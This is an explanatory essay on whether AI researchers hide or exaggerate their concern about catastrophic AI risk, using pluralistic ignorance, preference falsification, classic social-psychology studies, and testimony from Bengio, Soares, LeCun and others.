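# Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification about AI risk among researchers

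## How a group can misjudge or misstate its own opinion

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think. Preference falsification occurs when people publicly state a view that differs from their private one because they expect social rewards or penalties. Social scientists have used the two ideas to explain why unpopular customs last so long and why some governments that looked secure fell within weeks. People who follow artificial intelligence now apply them to AI researchers, especially to their views on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, including human extinction.

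Some people think researchers are more worried about catastrophic risk than they admit, or than their colleagues suppose. Others think researchers gain by sounding more worried than they are, and still others think most researchers say what they believe. The answer may differ between machine learning researchers in general and the AI safety community, the researchers and supporters who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Researchers also don't always misjudge their peers. In a 2022 survey, natural language processing researchers guessed their peers' average concern about AI catastrophe almost exactly.

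The social psychologist Floyd Allport coined the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book with his student Daniel Katz, as Dale Miller recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Allport had written in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". When Katz surveyed students at Syracuse University, most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed most other members objected. Few psychologists took the idea up at first. Miller counts 13 entries for the term in the main psychology database over the five decades after it was coined, fewer than in 2022 alone. The word "ignorance" is a little misleading, since members of such a group feel sure they know where it stands but are wrong.

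The concept of preference falsification comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who built a theory of sudden political change on it in the 1990s. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A researcher's estimate of a risk is strictly a belief, not a preference, but people can adjust the beliefs they state to suit an audience just as easily.

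### A department of 100 researchers

In a hypothetical university department of 100 researchers, 60 say in confidence that they are worried about catastrophic risk from AI. This is the private view, which is what a person thinks, whether or not they say it. Only 20 have ever said they are worried under their own names where colleagues could hear, which is the public view. All 100 then answer a prediction question, a survey question that asks respondents to guess how the others answered. On average they guess that 25 of the 100 are worried, which is the perceived peer view.

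Two subtractions describe the department:

- Falsification gap = share who hold the view in private − share who state it in public = 60 − 20 = 40 points.
- Misperception gap = average predicted share − share who report holding the view = 25 − 60 = −35 points.

A positive falsification gap means that people are keeping their worry to themselves, and a negative gap means that more people say they are worried than actually are. A negative misperception gap means that people underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried.

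Both gaps here plausibly arise because 40 worried people keep quiet, so their colleagues hear only 20 voices and guess a little above 20. But the department could have either gap without the other. Suppose the head runs an anonymous poll and posts the total, so everyone knows that 60 are worried. The 40 may still keep quiet, perhaps because they fear a penalty from a funder or an employer rather than from their colleagues. In that case the falsification gap is still 40, although the misperception gap has fallen to zero.

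Now suppose that nobody hides their opinion. The 60 worried researchers all say they are worried when the subject comes up, but it seldom does. Five of their unworried colleagues write about it every week, speak on every panel and fill the department's mailing list. People remember those five, and their average guess at the number of worried researchers is again 25. The falsification gap is zero, but the misperception gap is −35.

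The signs can also flip. Suppose only 20 were worried but 45 said they were, because expressing worry had become expected. If their colleagues believed them, the falsification gap would be −25 and the misperception gap +25.

| Department | Worried in private | Say so in public | Average guess | Falsification gap | Misperception gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet worry, misread | 60 | 20 | 25 | 40 | −35 |
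| Quiet worry, known to all | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Open worry, a few loud doubters | 60 | 60 | 25 | 0 | −35 |
| Professed worry, believed | 20 | 45 | 45 | −25 | +25 |

Vocal minorities have misled real groups, much like the department with the loud doubters. Miller describes a 1972 study by Charles Korte at Vassar College, then markedly liberal, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Korte attributed this to a vocal minority made up of the most liberal students and faculty. Similarly, studies of prisons found that the most hardline guards and inmates tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, and both groups came to think their own side was harsher than it was. Even one outspoken person can have this effect. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) retells Richard Schanck's 1930s study of a small community he called Elm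 Hollow, where a church leader known as "Mrs. Salt" spoke up for strict views and hardly anyone contradicted her in public. Church members told Schanck that the others' private views were much closer to hers than their own were.

Elm Hollow combines the two problems, since the neighbours' silence contributed as much as Mrs. Salt's talking. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested why people who keep quiet themselves take other people's silence at face value. They gave students an almost incomprehensible paper and told them to find the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. None did, yet according to Wardwell's summary, they predicted that 37% of other participants would ask for help. They knew that embarrassment had stopped them from asking, but assumed it affected others less. Someone who reasons this way and sees a room full of people sitting still will conclude that the others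 understood the paper.

Ross and Wang (2025), however, argue in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that social scientists have conflated the two concepts, and propose that preference falsification only sometimes supports pluralistic ignorance. They also treat the word "private" as an idealisation. Few people hide an opinion from everybody; they voice it to some audiences and a different one to others. A researcher might talk freely about extinction over dinner with two friends and call the subject speculative in a faculty meeting. Some people, on Ross and Wang's account, have no settled view to hide. They suggest that there may be no fact about whether a typical student drinker approves of heavy drinking, because the student has never had to work it out. The same could be true of a researcher who has never tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe and gives a number only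 to answer a survey question.

Both gaps are differences between totals, so opposite errors cancel out. If 20 worried researchers in a department kept quiet while 20 unworried ones feigned concern, the falsification gap would be zero even though 40 people were misrepresenting their views. A positive falsification gap also includes people who haven't voiced their view simply because nobody asked, so calling it falsification requires some evidence about motive.

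### Drinking at Princeton

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known measurement of pluralistic ignorance, a set of four studies about Princeton students and alcohol. In the first, they asked students how comfortable they felt with their fellow students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. The students rated themselves as clearly less comfortable than the average student. A whole student body can't be less comfortable than its own average, so if the sample was representative, the students were misjudging their peers. They also underestimated how much other students' opinions varied.

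The first study was open to two obvious objections. Every student had answered the questions in the same order, and "the average student" is a vague phrase that may bring a caricature to mind. By Wardwell's account, in the second study Prentice and Miller had half the students answer the other question first and asked about friends instead of the average student, but the difference remained.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked a later class the same pair of questions. On a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable), 143 first-year students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. The gap of about 0.8 points is modest, and some of it may not be error, because these students were in their first week of classes and the "average Princeton student" they had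 to imagine included older ones who perhaps really were more at ease. The 1993 study is less open to this problem because Prentice and Miller surveyed students from all four years. Schroeder and Prentice also cite a starker result from another campus survey, in which students picked one of five statements about drinking. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them as the general campus attitude.

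Prentice and Miller's third and fourth studies examined how such a mistake affects people. In the third, they questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. The men's attitudes had moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, but the women's had not. The fourth study concerned a ban on beer kegs that the university had introduced in 1991, to loud protest. Students thought that the average student disliked the ban more than they did. McRaney (2014) describes the episode as a noisy minority persuading the majority that it was the minority. Students who thought their views differed most from the average were less willing to act against the ban and less likely to plan on attending reunions. These results are correlations, so students who already felt detached from Princeton may have been more likely to think themselves unusual.

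Schroeder and Prentice tested cause more directly by assigning new students to one of two discussions, one about pluralistic ignorance and the Princeton findings, the other about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported 3.10 drinks a week and the second 5.05, a difference just at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Yet the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others had narrowed by the same amount in both groups. Learning about the misperception seems to have weakened the norm's influence without changing what students thought the norm was.

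The comfort questions cannot detect preference falsification, because they compare what students think with what they think others think, and leave out what anyone said aloud. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, of whom 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. That figure includes students who pretended only once, and students who mislead professors may also mislead an interviewer. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether those students misjudged one another's views. To separate pluralistic ignorance from preference falsification among AI researchers, a study needs to measure each researcher's private view, public view and guess about colleagues' views.

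Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* points out that the true norm has to come from a sample that represents the group. If worried researchers are more likely to fill in a survey about AI risk, then a guess of 25 that doesn't match the survey may still be right about the department.

### Assuming that others agree

People also tend to think that others are more like themselves than they are. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and it's easy to confuse with pluralistic ignorance because both involve misjudging other people. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* calls the two mirror images. In its example, a heavy drinker imagines that everybody drinks heavily, while a light drinker goes along with the crowd and imagines that everybody else enjoys it. Miller's distinction is more useful for reading survey data. Miller treats false consensus as a correlation, in which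 people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, and pluralistic ignorance as an error in the group's average estimate.

So a group can show both. In the department where 60 of the 100 researchers are worried, the average guess of 25 could come from worried researchers guessing 35 and unworried ones guessing 10, since (60 × 35 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 25. The worried researchers would then guess higher than the unworried ones, but both guesses would be far below 60.

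False consensus can also occur alone. If the worried guess 70 and the unworried guess 45, the average guess is (60 × 70 + 40 × 45) / 100 = 60, which is exactly right even though every guess is wrong.

Such individual errors cancel only roughly across a group, though Miller says that they cancel. If every worried member overestimates the share who are worried, *p*, by *d* points and every unworried member underestimates it by *d* points, the average error is *d*(2*p* − 1), which is zero when the group splits evenly. If *d* is 10 points and only a tenth of the group is worried, the average guess is 8 points too low, even if no one has been unusually quiet or vocal about their views. A small misperception gap in a lopsided group is therefore weak evidence of a social cause.

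Miller writes that people are generally very good at estimating how widespread opinions are, and that researchers have mostly stumbled on cases of pluralistic ignorance rather than predicted them. But large misjudgments do occur. Simply Psychology describes a 2022 survey in which between two-thirds and four-fifths of Americans supported major climate policies, while respondents guessed that well under half did.

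### Forecasts that nobody will score

When a group misjudges its own opinion, the error does more harm to knowledge if the opinion is a forecast of human extinction than if it is about beer or fraternities, because there is little else to check extinction forecasts against.

A weather forecaster who says the chance of rain is 10% when she believes it is 30% will score badly within a few months, once someone compares her forecasts with the weather. Suppose one AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If people survive to 2100, the first researcher will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence will favour the second by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1. An observer who began by trusting the two equally should then favour the second by about 52 to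 48, but that evidence would arrive in about 75 years, too late to be useful. Scores on nearer questions, such as when an AI system will pass some test, can show who forecasts well, but not whether a forecaster's stated number for extinction is the one she believes.

A researcher who believes the risk is 10% but says 1%, or the reverse, faces no penalty for inaccuracy, so no factual check offsets whatever social rewards there are for a particular answer.

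Readers then have to lean on what experts say and on what they suppose experts believe. Think of a legislator who wants to know how many people in the imaginary department are worried. If she counts public statements she gets 20. If she rings up a well-connected member and asks what the field thinks, she gets about 25. An anonymous survey would give her 60, provided that the right people answer it and answer honestly. The first two figures roughly agree, which will make them look reliable. (None of the three tells her whether the 60 are right to worry.)

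It is reasonable to treat the judgement of informed colleagues as evidence, so a researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% but thinks three-quarters of the department is unconcerned has a reason to lower that estimate. The men at Princeton moved towards a norm that did not exist. If enough worried researchers did the same, the number privately worried could fall from 60 to 25, the number everyone had guessed. With 20 still speaking up, the falsification gap would be 5 points and the misperception gap zero, and a survey of the department at that point would find that its members judged their colleagues' views accurately.

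## The view that researchers understate their concern

The evidence that AI researchers worry more about catastrophic risk than they let on is mostly testimony. The best-known example comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. In 2023 he began to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and later that year he tried to explain why he hadn't worried sooner.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but didn't absorb what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected plenty of benefits before then. He was glad that others studied AI safety, but he continued his own research, "somehow looking the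 other way". When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, he was impressed enough to start rethinking his views, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio suspects that his colleagues avoid thinking about the risks for similar reasons. "Most of us want to see ourselves as fundamentally good," he writes, and it hurts to think that one's work may be destructive, so people dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME profile from the same year, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

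Garrison Lovely asked Yoshua Bengio in autumn 2023 how machine learning researchers now saw the idea of extinction, in the interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Bengio guessed, laughing, that the share who paid attention had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He said that a majority still "feel uncomfortable about the question", and the first reason he gave was that the risks make little sense to anyone who hasn't read about them. He also discussed "taboos among AI researchers" in an October 2023 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*. Of these obstacles, only a taboo would lead to preference falsification, because researchers who have never read about the risk, or who avoid thinking about it, have no worry to hide.

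Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many people hide or play down their worry about AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. In its 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he calls many people who understand the danger "too cowardly" in how they talk about it. He argues that if you sound ashamed of a belief, listeners will treat it as shameful.

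Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official responded with a much bigger worry, that a self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares also says that some members of Congress privately praised the book he was about to publish, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none would endorse it in public. He and his co-author also approached about seven national security professionals, who were more forthcoming. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement.

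Most of this concerns politicians and policy staff. Soares reports only one thing about researchers, which is that most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book. They could have had many reasons, including that they thought it was wrong. The timid dinner guests may also have been choosing their words to persuade. Soares says people regularly accuse him of ignoring a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He has had that argument with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial to pass, while Soares thought it asked for so little that politicians took it for ordinary industry regulation. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

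### What would keep a researcher quiet

At least four things could hold back a worried researcher, and each should leave a different trace.

| What holds people back | Where silence should be deepest | Worry in anonymous answers | What should end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of seeming unscientific | Across the field, above all on extinction | Higher than in public | Respected scientists speaking first |
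| Dependence on reviewers and funders | Students and staff without permanent posts | Higher than in public | Tenure, or a sympathetic funder |
| Employers' rules | Companies, above all on their own conduct | Higher than in public, if staff trust the survey | Leaving, or a change in the rules |
| Discomfort at doubting one's life's work | People who have invested most in building AI | About the same as in public | New evidence, or a change of career |

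Bengio gives some support to the idea that researchers fear seeming unscientific. He told Lovely that some colleagues are uneasy because he can't simulate human behaviour and future research the way climate scientists simulate the climate. His essay also repeats the physicist Leo Szilard's story about a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi saw perhaps a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. An AI researcher who shared Fermi's idea of caution could privately put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and say almost nothing about it without feeling dishonest.

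But if embarrassment was the main reason researchers understated their concern, the gap between their private and public views should be smaller now than in 2022. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and other notable people also signed, which should have made such concern less embarrassing to express.

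The evidence about reviewers and funders is thinner. Neither Bengio's essay nor Soares's post mentions a rejected paper or a lost grant. The closest example is David Krueger, whose master's degree Bengio supervised and who was already very concerned about extinction as a student. Bengio says he "didn't really pay too much attention". A student might conclude from a supervisor's indifference that the subject won't help a career. But Krueger expressed his concern clearly enough that Bengio remembered it a decade later, and Krueger went on to do a doctorate with one of Bengio's colleagues.

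Some employers' rules against speaking out are documented. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity, and it released most former staff from the promise.

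In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, open anonymous channels for reporting concerns, tolerate criticism and refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels fail. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars leading AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers, but it doesn't protect researchers who go to the press.

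OpenAI's agreements forbade former employees from criticizing the company, but not from saying that AI might kill everyone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and the heads of other leading laboratories signed the 2023 extinction statement. The agreements are therefore better evidence that researchers hide complaints about their employers than that they hide their estimates of risk, although the two overlap when a researcher thinks the risk is high because of how the employer behaves.

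Bengio describes one reason most fully, the discomfort of doubting one's life's work. This is a form of self-persuasion, not preference falsification. He would presumably have reported little worry in an anonymous survey in 2021, and meant it. His public view changed soon after his private one. His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and in those months he signed a letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

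It is also the hardest of the four to test, because anyone can use it to dismiss any low estimate of the risk as wishful thinking. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI would also be uncomfortable to learn that the danger was small. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to look for self-serving bias in their own views. One could compare researchers with others who know as much about AI but have less to lose from a gloomy answer, such as those about to retire or change fields.

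### The smoke-filled room

Fear of looking foolish could affect a whole group more than any one member, if each person's calm reassures the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and Soares's co-author, argued in a 2017 essay that this was happening with AI. He based the argument on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley.

Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while white smoke came through a wall vent. According to a psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, 75% of those working alone reported the smoke within four minutes, but only one of the eight three-person groups (12%) did. In five of the groups, nobody reported it even after it filled the room. If three people each independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Yudkowsky also cites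 a version in which two actors sat with each participant and feigned apathy, and only 10% of participants responded.

Yudkowsky's explanation, which Katja Grace (2021) sets out step by step in a reply, is that people don't want to look frightened. Each person acts calm while watching the others, and takes their calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AI. People will be able to argue about what any progress means, so he thinks they will continue not to act. He also thinks they mistake their fear of being judged for uncertainty about the danger.

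If he is right about that, even an anonymous survey may miss the problem, because a researcher who mistakes her embarrassment for doubt will report doubt. Grace notes that Latané and Darley themselves favoured a different explanation, in which people surrounded by calm neighbours fail to see the smoke as dangerous. In that explanation, too, nobody is hiding anything. The experiment shows that a group can underreact badly, but the falsification gap could still be close to zero.

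The comparison with a profession is loose in other ways. Latané and Darley's participants had a few minutes and relied mostly on one another's faces, while researchers have years and can publish arguments for others to check. Grace tentatively accepts that shame suppresses caution, but thinks it slows the growth of concern without stopping it, because evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. She doubts that even real alarms do what Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. The summary of her reply in *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck* adds that climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all prompted a lot of caution without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

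Later research on bystanders partly supports Yudkowsky. CNM describes a 2011 meta-analysis of more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants. It confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect can even reverse in violent or dangerous emergencies, and CCTV footage of public violence in three countries showed bystanders intervening nine times out of ten. Extinction from AI is far more like ambiguous smoke than a street fight, so people may well be judging the danger by how others react. Krueger's experience also suggests that those who speak up won't necessarily be heard.

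However, the experimenters knew why the actors looked calm. Nobody can be so sure about AI researchers. Some of the calm ones may have studied the arguments and found them weak, in which case their calm is real evidence. (The smoke was harmless, so the groups that stayed put were right about the danger, if only by luck.)

### Climate scientists and "least drama"

In climate science, people could check whether experts had understated a danger. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) concluded from the available evidence that scientists had underpredicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises the research for governments. Sceptics had long accused climate scientists of the opposite, alarmism.

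Brysse and colleagues call this kind of understatement "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. Under those norms, an alarming forecast looks like a lapse of judgement. Their examples include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. AI researchers train in universities with many of the same norms, so it is reasonable to suspect they share the habit.

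But Brysse and colleagues could tell which way climate scientists had erred because the warming had begun and others had measured it. Researchers can check forecasts of what AI systems will soon be able to do in this way, but not forecasts of extinction. Bengio says that ChatGPT's command of language completely surprised him and many others, which suggests that researchers had underestimated the speed of progress. But researchers can underestimate progress without concealing any worry, and those who expect rapid progress don't necessarily expect disaster.

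The norms also have fewer ways to affect estimates of AI risk. A climate scientist who wants to sound moderate can choose the lower end of a model's range, and the many scientists who write an IPCC report may settle on a figure that nobody finds alarming. An AI researcher who gives a probability of extinction usually has no model behind it and no co-authors to satisfy. A restrained researcher might then give a low number or refuse to give one.

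Even for climate, the evidence comes from published projections, which don't show whether scientists privately expected worse. They may have sincerely believed the cautious figures. The study is therefore a better precedent for researchers underestimating a risk than for researchers hiding their concern.

### Off the record

Off-the-record conversations can help show whether researchers are hiding their concerns. The journalist Jasmine Sun has held such conversations, each lasting about an hour, with researchers at the leading AI companies, including both friends and strangers. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she likes to ask them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They called it a scary time and doubted that many jobs would be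 left. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" in the industry that mass job losses will come within a few years.

Mass unemployment falls well short of catastrophe, and Sun reports no similar consensus about extinction. A few influential people told her privately that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge, and one said at a workshop that he was more worried about humans, whom he called "the monkeys", remaining in control. Sun doesn't believe this view is common in the laboratories. But a researcher who holds it has an obvious reason to keep it off the record, so it would be a mistake to assume that the views researchers hide are always fears.

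Sun found a social penalty for caution. "Doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and people who want AI to move faster use it against anyone who would slow or regulate the technology. The insult implies a lack of ambition more than a lack of rigour, so it gives researchers a reason to understate their concern besides the fear of seeming unscientific. Sun thinks the label steers young people away from safety work, although technical safety research seems less affected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have warned about the risks.

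Executives' private and public views may differ mostly in tone. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its writers privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a killer pathogen made with AI's help. But a month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons. According to Axios, the people building the technology say the same thing in public "in more careful ways". Executives are freer to speak than their staff, so their openness doesn't rule out silence among staff.

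Neither Sun nor Axios drew a random sample or compared each person's private answers with a record of their public ones, so nobody can calculate a falsification gap from these conversations. Testimony from people who have come forward has a more basic weakness, because it leaves out everyone who still hides their concern. Suppose 50 researchers in one department hide their worry and five eventually admit it, while in another department only five hide it and all five admit it. An outsider hears five confessions from each department and can't tell which had more people hiding their worry.

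People who speak out can describe their own past with some authority, but they are guessing at their colleagues' private views. Bengio's remark about an uncomfortable majority reflects his perception of his peers, and someone who once avoided a subject may be too quick to think that others are avoiding it. Soares also hears from an unrepresentative group, since worried researchers and politicians have more reason than unworried ones to confide in the president of MIRI.

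## The view that researchers overstate their concern

Suppose a researcher who works on AI safety tells a reporter that there is a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A listener who thinks that number is far too high could explain it in several ways. She may privately think the chance is 2% and say 20% because it gets her quoted. She may believe 20% but be wrong, because her friends and employers have rewarded gloomy conclusions for years. Or she may have believed it since she was a student, which is why she went into safety research and why the reporter called her.

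A researcher who publicly puts the risk at 20% but privately thinks it is 2% is falsifying her view. Only this kind of overstatement makes the falsification gap, private concern minus public concern, negative. An anonymous survey could reveal it, since she would have little reason to write 20% there. But the survey wouldn't show whether a sincere high estimate came from honest error or from selection, the tendency of people who are already worried to end up in certain jobs. To tell those apart, someone would need to have asked the researchers before they took the jobs. Selection doesn't imply that a researcher's estimate is wrong, and it misleads only people who assume she is a typical AI researcher.

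People who think researchers overstate their concern often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that AI companies profit from describing their products as dangerously powerful. The second is that members of the AI safety community gain standing, jobs or grants by giving high probabilities of catastrophe. The third is that conferences and the press favour dramatic warnings over reports of the harm AI already does. All three could be true without anyone misstating their private views, and most of the critics are claiming that researchers are mistaken or that worried researchers are overrepresented.

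### Danger as a selling point

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the machine learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng listed commercial motives for making frightening claims about AI. He argued that investors who believe a technology could destroy the world will think it worth a lot of money. Such claims are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company pose as the safe alternative to its rivals. They may also persuade governments to impose rules that competitors struggle to meet, particularly competitors that release their models for anyone to download. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, extends the argument to ordinary users. If AI can end civilisation, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings when he wrote.

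In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of existential risk also benefits the industry as a distraction. He contrasts AI executives with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about future harm so that present harm such as discrimination and deepfakes looks small and politicians conclude that only the companies that make the technology can control it.

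His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

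The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, and it alarmed people who had nothing to gain from a weaker AI Act, including Bengio. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned this. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. They could have done so while believing it.

The cigarette comparison can also be used against the view that researchers overstate their concern. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products because admitting them is expensive, and Kayser-Bril says even the nuclear industry did this. Anyone suing an AI company after an accident could quote its warnings, and governments can act on them too. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. A ban like that is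 easier to defend when the maker has called its own technology dangerous.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks the companies want regulation. In November 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he replied to a senator's comments on an AI-powered cyberattack that Anthropic had publicised: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture here means using fear to win rules that favour one's own company. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That month Amodei called the argument between people who fear capture and people who want AI distributed widely a false choice (Fortune, 2026).

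Amodei's proposals don't fit well with the accusation that he overstates AI risk to crush competitors. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls them timid and criticizes them for beginning with transparency, which would be an unlikely way to do that. But it adds that the gap between his warnings and his proposals makes the warnings easy to dismiss as hype, since someone who expected disaster might ask for more.

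LeCun has also made two remarks that seem to conflict. In May 2026 he said that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). Five months later he called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The remarks are compatible if he had different claims in mind. In May he was talking mainly about jobs. Employers might buy AI that a company says can do half of all entry-level office work, but few customers want a product that might kill them. Commercial motives therefore explain boasts about what AI can do better than they explain warnings of extinction, although both may impress the same investor.

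### If they believed it, they would stop

The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closest to accusing the companies of lying. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such announcements "doom trolling." He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are making millions of people anxious to enrich a few shareholders.

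The fact that companies carry on doesn't establish the second explanation, falsification, because people can fear a technology and still build it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes the usual reasoning that if conscientious people don't develop AI, worse people will. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if a rival builds it first and 15% if his own company does. If he is sure that somebody will build it, he will think that carrying on lowers the risk by five percentage points. His reasoning may be self-serving, and Newport would still say he should try to stop the rival, but he isn't pretending to be afraid. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* adds that an engineer may expect everyone to die and still keep working, partly because he doubts his own choices matter.

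In another post, Newport blames the companies' "ideological commitments to superintelligence", which accuses them of believing too much rather than of being insincere. LeCun similarly told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that effective altruists working in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have made AI risk their priority.) Seymour says he doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, or of Evan Hubinger, who stayed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that such a warning can be both alarmism and advertising, "intentional or not".

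Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attributed warnings about AI to both bad motives and honest mistakes. In January 2026 he said that companies asking for more AI regulation had "deeply conflicted" intentions, TechSpot reported. In May he told an interviewer that "the doomers want to scare you", but a few minutes later he said that "in all of their good intentions, they think they're warning us" (transcript in Milken Institute, *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026). He has also said that some chief executives develop a "God complex", which Ma explains as assuming that they know everything (*Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026).

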